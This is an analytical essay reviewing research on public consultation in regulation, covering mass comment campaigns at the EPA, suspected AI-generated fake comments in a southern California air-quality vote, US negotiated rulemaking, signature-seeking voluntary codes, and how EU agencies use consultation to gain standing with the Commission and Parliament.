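Judge-Lord has since made the work part of a book project. On his website, he describes 10,894 hand-coded comments, up from 6,171 in the chapter, and states more firmly that campaigns affect policy indirectly by mobilising political oversight. The larger sample may justify the firmer claim. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Devin Judge-Lord* page, which lists his recent publications up to 2025, includes no journal article based on the chapter, so it is best to treat the indirect effect as plausible but unproven.

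### Form letters and lawyers' letters

Balla and colleagues (2022, *Regulation & Governance*) compared how the EPA responded to 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 of its rules with how it responded to comments submitted outside campaigns. They found that the agency cited campaigns less often and that its final rules generally did not match what commenters wanted, especially campaigners.

Balla and colleagues give more detail in a working-paper version. They took up to 20 comments from companies and organisations on each rule and searched the EPA's response documents for every comment's identification number. The EPA mentioned about 80% of the organisations' comments and about 80% of the campaigns at least once. But it mentioned the average organisation's comment 14 times and the average campaign 3 times.

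They also coded whether each rule had become stricter or more lenient between draft and final text in up to five respects, such as deadlines and monitoring. On average, the changes matched 42% of the requests in organisations' own comments and 26% of those in campaigns. The gap is hard to interpret, because regulated companies sent 81% of the organisations' comments, while groups that favour strict rules ran 68% of the campaigns. The EPA may therefore have been responding to who sent a comment rather than to whether it was part of a campaign. In the fullest statistical model, the difference between the two kinds of comment was no longer significant.

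Judge-Lord objects to this comparison. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who write long technical comments and a digital team that collects form letters, and both work for the same changes. The form letters may have made the EPA take the lawyers more seriously, so finding that it cites the lawyers more often doesn't show that the letters were useless. He would instead compare how well the lawyers do on rules when a campaign backs them and when none does. He also points out that 1,049 campaigns on 22 rules is nearly 50 per rule, but rarely more than two or three coalitions campaign on a rule, so groups that send the same demand should count as one observation.

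This is a good objection, and it means we can't use the EPA study to judge whether campaigns help the groups that run them. But when Judge-Lord made the comparison he prefers, he found little sign of a benefit either. The EPA study is still useful evidence of what officials do with the letters. Campaign letters averaged 227 words and seldom contained data, so officials had little to answer.

### Comments are not votes

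Many lawyers think officials should ignore how many comments support or oppose a rule. An agency has to decide on facts and reasoned analysis, so in their view a hundred thousand people saying "I oppose this" add almost nothing to the first. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took this position after several campaigns. In a statement that Judge-Lord quotes, it said that a rough count of comments for and against might give some insight into public interest in a topic, but that the law required it to decide on "the facts and the law in the rulemaking record as a whole".

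This is sound as a rule about reasons. If a filter clogs in winter, letters of support won't fix it, and an agency that justified the filter by counting letters would deserve to lose in court. The numbers are also a poor guide to what the public wants, because people choose whether to comment. Judge-Lord found in *Public Pressure* that 100 advocacy organisations had mobilised over 80% of all public comments. McCarthy's 87.1% therefore largely measured which organisations were better at reaching their supporters.

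However, a big response shows that an organisation can get people to act, and that it may do so again when the rule reaches Congress. Many campaigns collect postcodes to forward letters to the right legislator, so officials can often predict which legislators will telephone. Officials can also learn from the size of the response that a subject is more controversial than the agency had assumed. This information helps them judge how much resistance each option will meet, though not which option is best.

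The number of comments on each side is most informative when it is surprising. Most mass comments supported rules under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, so an official could have predicted their direction without reading them. If thousands of ordinary people support an industry that she thought had no public following, she has a reason to reconsider. Variety among the commenters can be informative in the same way. But Dwidar (2021) found in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* that although agencies preferred coalitions of different kinds of organisation, they did not show the same preference for coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business.

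The legal objection is also weaker where a rule depends on values. Congress often leaves agencies to decide who should bear a cost, or how to balance recreation against quiet in a national park, and expertise can't fully settle such questions. When the National Park Service opened some waters to jet skis, thousands of people wrote to oppose allowing them at all, and the agency didn't address that objection in its announcement. It could have explained why it disagreed without having to count the letters.

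### What a comment costs to send

Officials can infer how strongly people feel from the number of comments only because commenting takes effort. Suppose 100,000 supporters and 100,000 opponents know about a rule. If 5,000 supporters and 500 opponents care enough to spend half an hour writing a letter, an official will receive ten supportive letters for each opposing one and can infer that the supporters feel more strongly.

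Now suppose groups on both sides offer ready-made letters that take ten seconds to send, and 40,000 supporters and 35,000 opponents send one. The official learns that many people on both sides care a little, but she can no longer tell which side cares a lot. The letters still give her information, which she can interpret because their identical wording shows how little effort each one took.

AI removes that clue, because a language model can turn one message into 20,000 letters that differ in wording, tone and personal detail. Each looks as if somebody spent half an hour on it. Judge-Lord's method of matching ten-word phrases would miss many of them, and so would an agency that checks its mail for near-copies. The letters can also be longer and more technical than the old form letters, which adds to the reading that Wagner says already overwhelms agencies.

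A letter written with AI can be genuine. A retired nurse who asks a chatbot to tidy up her letter still holds the opinion in it, and the help may let her explain a problem she would otherwise have kept to herself. A letter in her name that she has never seen is fake even if a human wrote it. Officials measuring support need to know whether a real person agreed to send the letter, and then how much trouble that person took.

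### The South Coast campaign

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in southern California, considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that the board received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, a number the district's spokesperson called unusually high, and voted the rules down 7 to 5.

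The Los Angeles Times later obtained public records, which district staff corroborated, showing that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". GovTech, which reprinted the investigation, reports that a public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign. When district staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written or knew nothing of the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026), which gives the account of groups that wanted an investigation. They also pointed to similar allegations against CiviClick over gas projects in North Carolina. In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, as CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate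 AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports. (Astroturf is fake grassroots support.)

This is good evidence that some of the comments were false, but three denials from a small sample do not show how many. It is also unclear how much of the text a language model wrote. Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. Whether the comments decided the vote is uncertain too. They could have, since the rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had switched sides, but some of those seven may have opposed the rules anyway.

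Even if every comment was real, the board had little reason to be swayed by the total, because twenty thousand people are about 0.1% of the district's population. The board could have inferred from the number that someone was running a well-funded campaign, but not what most residents thought.

The agency would have learned much more from a random check. If staff contact 200 randomly chosen senders, all of them reply and 30 deny having written, then about 15% of the comments are false, give or take 5 percentage points. But many people will not answer, and invented people never will, so staff should report non-replies separately instead of assuming those comments are genuine. The check is far more useful before a vote than after it.

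### Sorting the responses

Agencies use simple methods to keep large campaigns manageable. The EPA posts one example of each form letter, along with its sponsor and the number of copies. Balla told a congressional subcommittee that the agency had largely absorbed mass campaigns into its existing practices. Text matching also saved Judge-Lord's assistants from reading the same letter thousands of times.

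Language models could also group comments that make the same point in different words. How accurate they need to be depends on what the drafter wants to know. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 comments support a rule, and the software misreads 5% of those on each side. It will report 77% support instead of 80%, which would hardly change anyone's view of the politics. But if a single comment contains a test result that would change the rule, software with the same error rate has a 5% chance of missing it, and will also flag about 500 comments that contain nothing new. A drafter looking for technical information should therefore have staff read the comments the software doesn't flag, or at least a random sample of them.

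She should also test the software on her own consultation before relying on it. Balla and colleagues had two people independently compare each draft with the final rule and brought in a third to settle disagreements. An agency could have two officials sort a few hundred responses in the same way, then compare the software's results with each official's. If the officials often disagree with each other, the categories are probably too vague for the software's accuracy score to mean much.

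## How negotiating a draft wins the agreement of those it binds

A drafter who knows which groups oppose a rule can try to win them over by letting them help write it. The groups get concessions and some control over the wording. In return, they comply without resistance, sign the text if it is a code, or promise not to sue. When the Environmental Protection Agency negotiated a standard for wood-burning stoves in 1986, every party except the agency agreed in writing not to challenge a final rule that matched the negotiated draft, as Coglianese (1997) reports in *Assessing Consensus*.

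What each side will accept depends on what it expects to happen without a deal. A stove manufacturer will accept a fairly strict draft if it expects the agency to issue a strict rule anyway, but it will concede very little if it thinks the agency will give up.

### Three reasons to agree

Firms may agree because the negotiated text suits their operations better and protects the public just as well. In 1991 the EPA proposed that a coal-fired power plant near the Grand Canyon cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted 90%, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks, the groups and the plant's owners settled on 90%, averaged over a year. The plant could make up for a bad week with cleaner ones later, and total emissions would fall by more than the EPA had proposed. But a yearly average allows some hazy days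 that a 30-day average would have prevented.

Firms may also agree because the rule has become weaker. The owners would presumably have welcomed a 40% cut too, but visitors to the canyon would have had dirtier air. Including environmental groups in the talks makes a weaker rule less likely, though the parties can still agree on terms that harm somebody who is absent. In talks on wood furniture coatings, environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other hazardous chemicals. The parties agreed to list chemicals "of potential concern" that the industry was not using, which cost the furniture makers little. Three chemical trade associations that had no place in the talks then sued over the list.

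Finally, firms may accept a rule they dislike because they think the drafter treated them fairly. In *Public Engagement and Transparency in Regulation*, Nash and Walters (2015) conclude from earlier research that regulators can gain legitimacy by giving people a voice, showing them respect and explaining decisions clearly. A drafter can win this kind of support without weakening the rule, but can also easily lose it. Coglianese points out that a firm feels worse about an unwelcome rule if it thinks the agency broke a deal. Student loan companies accused the Department of Education of doing this after one negotiation.

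An official can partly separate these causes by looking at who agrees. If firms that never attended a meeting like the text as much as those that did, fair treatment in the meetings probably doesn't explain their support. She can then check whether the text would reduce the harm as much as the earlier draft. If so, the rule fits better; otherwise, it is weaker. The comparison between firms is rough, because those that attended may have been more cooperative to begin with.

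### The American procedure

The main test of whether negotiating a draft wins agreement is the US practice of negotiated rulemaking. Philip Harter, an administrative lawyer, made the case for it in 1982. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, he thought a "malaise" had settled over federal rulemaking because agencies and affected groups dealt with each other defensively and at arm's length.

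Kerwin and Langbein (1995), in *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency*, summarise Harter's argument for negotiating rules. In ordinary rulemaking, groups take extreme positions and pay for research to defend them. In a negotiation, they can say what they care about most and trade away the rest. For example, a manufacturer that mainly wants a later deadline might accept the tests that an environmental group mainly wants. Harter expected negotiated rules to be better informed and quicker to write, and the parties to comply more readily and sue less.

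He recommended negotiation only under certain conditions. Each side needed enough power that the others could not ignore it, and he thought 15 participants was a rough limit. The facts had to be clear enough to discuss, the issues had to allow trades, and nobody should have to give up a deeply held value. The parties also had to know that the agency would decide by a certain date if they failed to agree.

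The Federal Aviation Administration began the first formal negotiation in 1983, on working hours for flight crews. Congress set out the procedure in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990:

1. The head of the agency decides whether negotiation suits the rule. The criteria include a limited number of affected interests and a reasonable chance of consensus within a fixed period.
2. The agency publishes a notice naming the interests and their proposed representatives. Anyone left out has 30 days to comment or apply for a seat.
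3. The agency sets up a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, that includes its own representative. A neutral mediator may chair the meetings.
4. The committee tries to reach consensus, which means unanimity unless all the members agree on a lower threshold.
5. If it succeeds, it sends its draft to the agency, which normally publishes it as the proposed rule and takes comments from the public as usual.

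The last step limits what the agency can promise. The agency must consider comments from people who did not take part in the negotiation, and these may give it good reasons to change the deal. Under the Act, courts also may not give a negotiated rule more deference than any other rule.

Susan Rose-Ackerman argued that negotiation clarifies what each party wants but does not help the parties get scientific or technical information they lack. If she is right, negotiation is much better for building support than for learning how a technology works. Harter expected it to do both, because opponents who meet face to face can question each other's evidence. Rose-Ackerman also thought the results would be undemocratic unless every interest was adequately represented, which she considered unrealistic for environmental rules.

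### Time and lawsuits

By the end of 1996, federal agencies had announced 67 negotiations and abandoned 13 of them. They had issued 35 negotiated rules, less than 0.1% of their final rules since 1983. Coglianese focused on the EPA, which had issued 12 of them.

An earlier study found that four negotiated EPA rules took an average of 778 days, compared with 1,108 days for a larger group of the agency's rules. Coglianese found that all 12 completed negotiated rules averaged 1,013 days. Three more were still unfinished, and if the agency had issued them at the end of 1996, the average for all 15 would have been 1,129 days. Negotiation also took more of people's working time, according to an internal EPA report.

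Coglianese counted 1,568 EPA rules and 411 court cases challenging EPA rules from 1987 to 1991, a rate of 26%. Among significant rules under two major environmental laws, which are a fairer comparison for negotiated rules, the rate was 35%. Opponents had sued over six of the 12 negotiated rules, or 50%. Members of Congress had repeatedly said that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, and a White House review claimed that negotiation had reduced this to 20%. The 80% figure came from speeches by a former head of the agency and had no analysis behind it.

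Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If the true rate for negotiated rules were 35%, six or more of the 12 would still end up in court about one time in five. But if the true rate were 20%, this would happen only about one time in fifty, so the White House's claim was very probably wrong.

Harter called the study "fundamentally flawed". He objected to how Coglianese measured time, and pointed out that a rule on leaks from chemical equipment took five years partly because Congress changed the law after the talks. He also thought the lawsuits over a gasoline rule arose from the statute rather than the negotiation. Coglianese answered that new laws and unclear statutes also cause trouble for ordinary rules.

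This is a reasonable answer when comparing large groups, but a single outlier can distort an average of only 12 rules. One party walked out of the talks on a rule protecting farmworkers from pesticides, and that rule took 2,528 days. The other 11 averaged about 876 days. However, Coglianese started counting when the agency announced a negotiation, which left out about four months of preparation for the four rules in the earlier study. Adding four months to the 876 days makes negotiation only about 100 days faster than the comparison group, even with the pesticide rule excluded.

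Harter's argument about the lawsuits was stronger. In 1996 he told Congress that nobody had ever sued over a negotiated rule that the agency issued "intact", and in 2000 he argued that Coglianese had failed to distinguish between kinds of challenge. Some of the suits were minor. One oil company pointed out an inconsistency between two models in the gasoline rule, and the EPA admitted the error and fixed it. A water suppliers' association sued over a monitoring procedure that it said had not been in the proposed rule, then dropped the suit after discussions with the agency.

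Judges ruled on only two of the six disputes. But the main appeals court decided only 29% of challenges to EPA rules from 1979 to 1990, so leaving out minor suits would also lower the litigation rate for ordinary rules. Coglianese published a full rebuttal in 2001 and stood by his findings.

In five of the six cases, those who sued included groups whose interests had been represented in the negotiations. One of those five negotiations, on injecting hazardous waste underground, had never reached full consensus. In two others, the groups objected at least partly to provisions that the talks had not settled. The clearest failure was a rule on asbestos in schools. An industry association signed a limited consensus statement, then sued unsuccessfully because the rule did not define a safe level of exposure. So negotiators may keep their promises on the points they settled, but an agreement rarely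 covers everything in a final rule.

### How the choice of rules affects the results

Agencies choose which rules to negotiate, and this could bias the comparison in either direction. Coglianese thinks it favours negotiation, because agencies are supposed to pick rules with few parties and good prospects of agreement, which should attract fewer lawsuits anyway. He also found two rules for which the EPA had considered or begun negotiation and then abandoned it. Both ended up in court, but they count as ordinary rules in the comparison.

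Kerwin and Langbein's interviews make this less certain. Participants did not describe the EPA as applying the official criteria systematically. When asked why the agency had chosen to negotiate a rule, they mentioned simple or clear issues most often (12% of mentions), but also high conflict (9%), avoiding litigation (8%) and complex or controversial issues (7%). For the asbestos rule and one on coke ovens, high conflict made up nearly two-fifths of the mentions. If officials chose rules because they expected a lawsuit, a 50% rate could be an improvement.

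Coglianese checked whether the negotiated rules were unusually important. A third of them were "major" rules, which mostly means rules costing more than $100 million a year, versus 29% of the earlier study's comparison group. This makes a large bias less likely, but a cheap rule can still cause a bitter fight. His study is good evidence against the large savings that advocates promised, though it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

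Kerwin and Langbein's evidence on how participants felt has its own selection problem. They interviewed 101 people from eight EPA negotiations, and 78% said the benefits of taking part exceeded the costs. But only six of the 101 came from the one negotiation in the sample that had failed to reach consensus. The researchers dropped the farmworker negotiation because they could not find enough of its participants. They also interviewed only people who had taken part, and even among them, 35% said at least one affected interest was missing. Environmental groups were less satisfied than others.

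In a second phase, the researchers interviewed about 50 participants in six ordinary EPA rulemakings. Coglianese, who saw a draft of the study, reports that 76% of them thought the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, compared with 85% of participants in negotiated rulemakings. The difference was not statistically significant. People may therefore feel that taking part was worthwhile even if they didn't sit on a committee that writes the rule. Langbein later reported that participants rated negotiated rules as better and more timely than ordinary ones, though Coglianese disputes this work too.

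High satisfaction also doesn't show why people agreed. A company may find a negotiation worthwhile because the rule became more workable, because it became weaker, or because officials listened. Interviewers would have to ask about each reason separately and compare the answers with the rule's text.

### When success means signatures

The drafter of a voluntary code needs signatures, which are easy to count but can be a misleading measure of success.

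Suppose five equally important firms will sign a code only if its stringency is at most 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A code set at 2 gets all five signatures, while a code set at 10 gets one. A drafter who cares equally about stringency and the number of signatories can multiply them, as in the third column of the table. The last column shows the case where the law also binds firms that don't sign.

| Stringency of the code | Firms that sign | Stringency × signatories | Total if the law holds non-signatories to 4 |
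|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 26 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 28 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 26 |

Without a binding law, she should stop at 6 and lose two firms. Raising the code from 4 to 6 gains 2 from each of the three firms that stay, for a total of 6, and loses 4 from the firm that leaves. Raising it again to 8 would gain 4 from the two firms that stay and lose 6 from the one that leaves. A code that all five firms sign scores 10, the same as a code that only one signs.

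If she counts only signatures, she also can't tell the three causes of agreement apart. She could win a fourth firm by weakening the code from 6 to 4, for a total of 16. Or she could learn from the firms how to make the code easier to follow without reducing its effect. If this raises every firm's limit by 2, four firms will sign at 6, for a total of 24. Treating the fourth firm well might also persuade it to accept 6 instead of 4, which again gives 24, at least until it feels cheated.

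She also has to find out the firms' limits, which they have the usual reasons to misstate. Suppose each firm claims to accept only half of what it really would, so that the stated limits are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. She will calculate that 3 is the best level and expect three firms to sign. Four will actually sign, for a total of 12 instead of 18. The unexpected fourth signature is a sign that she set the code too low.

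If she knew each firm's true limit and could write separate terms for each, the total would be 30. A code with optional parts might bring the total closer to 30. But firms would tend to choose the easiest parts unless the harder ones brought some benefit, such as fewer inspections.

Often the law binds firms whether or not they sign, as with the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Suppose signing counts as compliance, and the regulator can hold every other firm to a stringency of 4. The best level for the code is now 8, even though only two firms sign, because the regulator keeps some control over firms that don't. If the regulator could hold non-signatories to the same level as the code, the drafter would not need to weaken the text to win signatures, though signatures might still save the regulator work.

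This depends on enforcement. If the regulator catches only half of the non-signatories that fall short and the rest do nothing, each non-signatory contributes 2 on average instead of 4. Levels 6 and 8 then both give a total of 22, and the drafter has much less reason to risk losing the third firm.

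## How consultation strengthens a regulator with its overseers and the public

An overseer can block a draft even if every firm accepts it. EU agencies always face this risk because they lack the authority to make rules that involve political judgement. They send their drafts to the European Commission, which can object, as can the European Parliament and the member states. An agency may therefore consult partly to gather support that it can show to its overseers.

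### Why outside support makes an agency hard to overrule

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed this idea in a 2001 book on American agencies between 1862 and 1928. He argued that agencies gain freedom by building coalitions of allies, which make it "costly for politicians to resist them" (quoted in Busuioc and Jevnaker 2022, *EU agencies' stakeholder bodies*). Bertelli and Busuioc (2021) extended the argument, writing of "reputation-sourced authority". An agency with loyal supporters can prevail even where the law gives someone else the final decision, because a politician who overrules it may lose votes or provoke other institutions.

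Suppose a ministry dislikes an agency's draft. Accepting it would do the ministry 3 units of political damage and overruling the agency would do 1, so the ministry overrules. If the agency wins over three large associations that would protest publicly, the damage from overruling might rise to 5, and the ministry would accept the draft. The agency could instead learn from the associations how to rewrite the part the ministry dislikes, which might cut the damage from accepting to 0.5, and the ministry would also accept. Only the rewriting improves the draft, but an outsider who sees just the ministry's decision can't tell which happened.

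Overseers may themselves want an agency to have supporters. The Commission needs Parliament and the member states not to block the rules it adopts. Even when the Commission likes a draft, it can answer critics and predict opposition better if the agency can show that many kinds of group had a say.

Agencies also have some control over who takes part in consultation. In a 2019 book on American agencies, Rachel Potter found that they widen participation when affected groups support their position, which makes it harder for overseers to interfere. She called this "procedural politicking".

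### Fire alarms

The comparison of interest groups to a fire alarm comes from an older theory that treats consultation as a tool for overseers rather than agencies. As Joosen, Leidorf-Tidå and Busuioc (2026) explain in *Who benefits from stakeholder consultations?*, McCubbins and Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators can watch an agency in two ways. They can check its work themselves through regular reports, meetings and hearings ("police patrol" oversight), or wait for interest groups, citizens or journalists to complain ("fire alarm" oversight). Waiting takes much less of their time, and they also learn from a complaint that some voters or organisations care enough about the subject to reward them for acting.

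Consultation gives these groups an early chance to warn of problems. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators can "stack the deck" by choosing procedures that give a say to the groups they favour.

The two theories make opposite predictions about a large consultation. If the agency is building a coalition, having many participants should discourage legislators from interfering, but if consultation works as a fire alarm, it should make them more likely to interfere. The predictions conflict less once we consider what participants think of the draft. A trade association has no reason to alert legislators to a draft it likes, and it won't defend the agency over one it hates. Legislators' response is harder to predict when hundreds of organisations take part and disagree.

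If legislators mainly wanted fire alarms, they should choose carefully which groups get close to an agency. Busuioc and Jevnaker checked this at all 34 decentralised EU agencies, using founding laws, internal rules and websites. Sixteen agencies had a standing stakeholder body. The law required one at 11 of them, and the other five had set one up voluntarily. Legislators had fully specified the membership at only five of the 11 agencies where the law required a body, so 11 of the 16 agencies, including the five with voluntary bodies, had at least some freedom to choose the members.

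Agencies used this freedom very differently. The border agency, Frontex, had a body of 14 members, while the asylum office, which works in the same field, had one with more than 230 organisations. The aviation safety agency's founding law required it to set up a body representing "the full range of interested parties" but did not otherwise specify the body's membership. The management board filled it mostly with industry representatives and gave it a role in rule-making, although the law had mainly referred to the work programme and fees.

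Legislators took much more care with the three agencies that supervise banks, insurers and securities markets. Their stakeholder groups have 30 members each, and the law sets the number of seats for each type of member. These agencies write important rules, and Parliament had been fighting the Commission over control of them. Busuioc and Jevnaker conclude that Parliament designs fire alarms carefully when its own powers are at stake and otherwise leaves agencies to fill "empty shells".

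This is good evidence that legislators often don't control who advises an agency, but weaker evidence of coalition-building, because Busuioc and Jevnaker count any choice legislators left open as reflecting the agency's preferences, whatever those were. An aviation agency might pick aircraft manufacturers as advisers because they are powerful allies or because they know how aircraft fail. Busuioc and Jevnaker accept that agencies may simply have wanted expertise.

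### How quickly the Commission adopts drafts

In *Keep your principals close, but your stakeholders closer*, Joosen, Verhoest and colleagues (2026) tested whether consultation helps agencies persuade the Commission. They collected 532 drafts for delegated and implementing acts, the detailed rules that put EU laws into effect. Five EU agencies had published these drafts by December 2023 after consulting the public. The agencies deal with aviation safety, banking, insurance and pensions, railways, and securities markets.

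The Commission eventually adopts almost all such drafts in some form, so the researchers measured an agency's authority by the number of days between the agency's proposal and the Commission's decision. They reasoned that the Commission spends less time on a draft when it trusts the agency. They used a Cox model, a statistical method that estimates how each feature of a draft changes the chance that the Commission adopts it on a given day, if it hasn't already.

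With each draft, the agency sends the Commission a report that summarises the comments and answers them. The researchers used these answers to measure signalled responsiveness, meaning how accommodating an agency says it was rather than how far it changed the text. Software counted the positive and negative words in the answers, and the score was the positive share of that total.

Drafts with only positive words in the agency's answers had 2.3 times the daily chance of adoption of drafts with only negative words. Few agencies are likely to write so one-sidedly, so a smaller difference is more informative. In a Cox model, going from 60% to 80% positive words multiplies the daily chance by 2.3 to the power of 0.2, or about 1.18. If the daily chance were constant and drafts otherwise waited an average of 300 days, this would cut the average wait to about 254 days.

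The researchers also tested four measures of who took part:

- the share of businesses, which they expected to help up to a point and then to make the Commission suspect capture
- the share of research organisations
- the diversity of participants
- the number of associations that represent their members at EU level.

None had a significant effect on its own. The researchers sorted participants into five types and measured diversity as the chance that two participants picked at random (with the same one allowed twice) are of different types. It is 0 if all are businesses and 0.5 if half are businesses and half are non-profit groups.

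Who takes part may still matter, because the estimates were extremely imprecise. The confidence interval for diversity extended to a daily chance 62 times as high, and the interval for the business share extended to 90 times. The study therefore provides some support for the idea that responsiveness helps, but very little evidence about whether a diverse consultation does.

EU-level associations did seem to matter when combined with other features of a consultation. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of associations raised the daily chance of adoption by an estimated 45% when participants were diverse, but lowered it by 16% when the agency signalled high responsiveness. The researchers suggest that the Commission suspects capture when an agency is very accommodating towards large lobby groups, and worries less when other kinds of participant are there to object.

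The associations' effect also depended on how many people took part and how much they disagreed. When few associations took part, drafts with many participants were adopted faster than drafts with few, but when many associations took part, they were adopted more slowly. Where opinions were mixed, drafts that drew many associations were adopted faster, while where there was little disagreement, the number of associations made no difference. The researchers think associations may help the Commission make sense of a divided debate.

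These explanations are plausible, but the researchers came up with most of them after seeing the results. They had predicted 14 interactions of this kind and found four worth reporting, three of them in the opposite direction from the prediction. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 14, so the pattern may be real. But the confidence intervals overlap a great deal, and the largest differences appear only when the number of associations is far above normal.

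### Other reasons for quick adoption

Speed is an imperfect measure of authority because it also depends heavily on things unrelated to trust, such as how many other drafts from the same agency are already waiting. Soon after submission, the daily chance of adoption fell by 75% for each waiting draft, and by less later on. One extra draft in the queue can therefore matter more at first than the difference between wholly negative and wholly positive answers. The researchers adjusted for the queue, but even their fullest model left most of the variation unexplained.

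The Commission may also adopt a draft quickly because it has already shaped it. In that case, quick adoption would show the Commission's power over the agency rather than the agency's authority. To check, the researchers read the minutes of 388 agency board meetings for signs that the Commission had given its opinion beforehand. Drafts with more of this early involvement moved more slowly at first and faster later. The information was missing for too many drafts to use in the main analysis, but including it did not change the main results. The researchers also compared the wording of drafts with that of the final acts and found that faster adoption went with greater similarity, at least for the aviation agency. They couldn't make this comparison for the three financial agencies, where the Commission can only accept a draft or send it back.

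A bigger problem is that some rules are uncontroversial. If an agency proposes a harmless change to a reporting form, participants will ask for small corrections, the agency will agree to them, and the Commission will adopt the rule quickly. The agency's friendly answers and the quick decision would then both result from the rule being uncontroversial, and neither would affect the other. Adjusting for the complexity of the draft and the number of participants removes only part of this problem, because a simple rule can still be very controversial.

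Word counts are also a crude measure of how responsive an agency says it was. An agency could refuse every request using only positive words, as in "We are pleased to confirm that our proposal is sound, fair and beneficial." A banking agency that agrees to change a rule on losses and defaults may have to use many negative words to say so. The researchers chose software because human readers could not reliably score the overall tone of such long texts. They argue that agencies can't misrepresent comments for long, because participants could complain to the Commission.

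The researchers meant to measure only what agencies signal, so they can't say whether real concessions would have the same effect. If the Commission responds to tone alone, an agency can gain authority by writing politely, even if it learns nothing from consultation. If the Commission responds to concessions, it might be rewarding agencies for fixing practical problems or for giving way to industry.

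A follow-up study could separate these possibilities by recording which requests each agency granted. If drafts with warm answers moved as quickly with no concessions as with many, tone would be the better explanation. If concessions mattered, researchers would still have to check whether each one improved the rule or only weakened it.

### Hearings in the European Parliament

Joosen, Leidorf-Tidå and Busuioc tested the fire alarm theory directly by studying whether Parliament paid more attention to agencies after certain kinds of consultation. They looked at 217 drafts that the three financial supervisors published between July 2014 and April 2019. For each draft, they counted how often Parliament's economic affairs committee discussed the agency in its monthly scrutiny session while Parliament had a formal right to examine the draft. The average was 1.47 times per draft.

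An increase of one standard deviation in the number of participants, or about 59 participants, was associated with about 37% more expected hearings. This fits the fire alarm theory and contradicts the idea that having many participants protects an agency from attention.

The diversity of participants made no detectable difference, but the average diversity score was only 0.18, the score of a consultation with 90% businesses and 10% non-profit groups. The data therefore included few of the broad coalitions that are supposed to discourage legislators.

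The researchers also found more hearings when opinions were polarised. They counted positive and negative words in the agency's summary of the comments and treated an even balance as complete polarisation. Polarisation is 0.4 if 80% of these words are positive, and 0.8 if 60% are. They estimate that an increase from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise the expected number of hearings by about 21%.

However, this index can't distinguish a dispute between banks and consumer groups from a consultation in which every participant likes the aim and dislikes the deadline. When most of the words are positive, as they usually were, a higher polarisation score also means that the comments were more critical. The result may therefore partly show that legislators respond to complaints, as the fire alarm theory predicts.

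In a direct test of tone, completely positive comments were associated with about 18% fewer hearings than completely negative ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result and the earlier one could both be right if hearings are most common when praise and criticism are about equal, and less common in the few consultations where almost everyone objects.

The number of participants had a larger effect on hearings when comments were positive, although the researchers had expected an angry crowd to attract the most hearings. They suggest that members of Parliament, like the legislators Judge-Lord describes, want credit for popular rules. Agencies may also lobby for a place on the agenda when they have good news to present.

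These results are hard to interpret because the researchers counted hearings about the agency, not only those about the draft. If the banking authority had ten drafts open when the committee questioned it about one of them, that hearing counted for all ten. Some hearings covered general working methods rather than a particular rule. Counting the same hearing several times can also make the estimates look more precise than they are.

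Hearings also don't measure how politically difficult it is to overrule an agency, which is the subject of Carpenter's theory. Members of Parliament can question an agency for two hours and then leave its rule alone because too many groups support it. Counting rejections would be a better test, but the Commission rarely rejects these agencies' drafts, so there would be few cases to study.

Even so, the two studies suggest that a large consultation may slightly speed up adoption by the Commission while bringing the agency more attention from Parliament. In the study of adoption speed, each additional participant raised the daily chance of adoption by about 0.1%, so 59 more would raise it by about 6%. In the study of hearings, an increase of 59 participants was associated with 37% more hearings.

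### Answers to comments as a way to build a reputation

Agencies can also try to impress overseers with how they answer comments. In *How regulatory agencies use stakeholder consultations to craft their reputation*, Fink and Ruffing (2021) describe four reputations an agency might want: for doing its job well, technical competence, following proper procedure, and caring about the public. They expect agencies to prefer a technical reputation, because politicians will hesitate to reject what looks like the best technical solution. But technical expertise is expensive, so an agency with fewer resources may emphasise procedure instead.

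One study compared how two energy regulators handled consultations on plans for electricity grids. The German Federal Network Agency oversees the national plan, while ACER, the EU's energy regulator, oversees the European one. Both received technical comments, on subjects such as future electricity demand, and procedural complaints about missing documents or unclear assumptions. The German agency, which has more resources, discussed the technical comments over many pages and dealt with the procedural ones briefly. It told grid operators exactly which calculations to run, such as the effect of a 10% fall in energy consumption. ACER gave precise instructions on how to run a consultation but answered the technical points vaguely.

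This fits the theory, but the difference may have a simpler cause, since an agency with few engineers will write vague answers to engineering questions even if it doesn't care about its reputation. And with only two agencies, we can't separate the effect of resources from other differences between a national regulator and a European one.

The comparison is still another reason to be cautious about treating an agency's answers as evidence of what it learned. An agency may write a long technical answer only to look competent, and it may respond briefly to a comment that it found very useful but would rather not discuss.

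Joosen (2025), in *Is That a Threat?*, treats each comment as a possible threat to the agency's reputation, because politicians, journalists or courts may use it against the agency if the agency ignores it. He used software to analyse 73,283 comments to the EU's aviation safety agency and found that a group's influence depended partly on what kind of criticism it made. So even a highly technical comment can influence an agency because the agency fears embarrassment, as well as because of the facts in the comment.

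### What the public thinks of agencies that consult

Public approval could also protect an agency, since politicians have less to gain from attacking a body that voters trust. Most people never take part in a consultation, so consultation can build this approval only if they think better of an agency for letting others take part.

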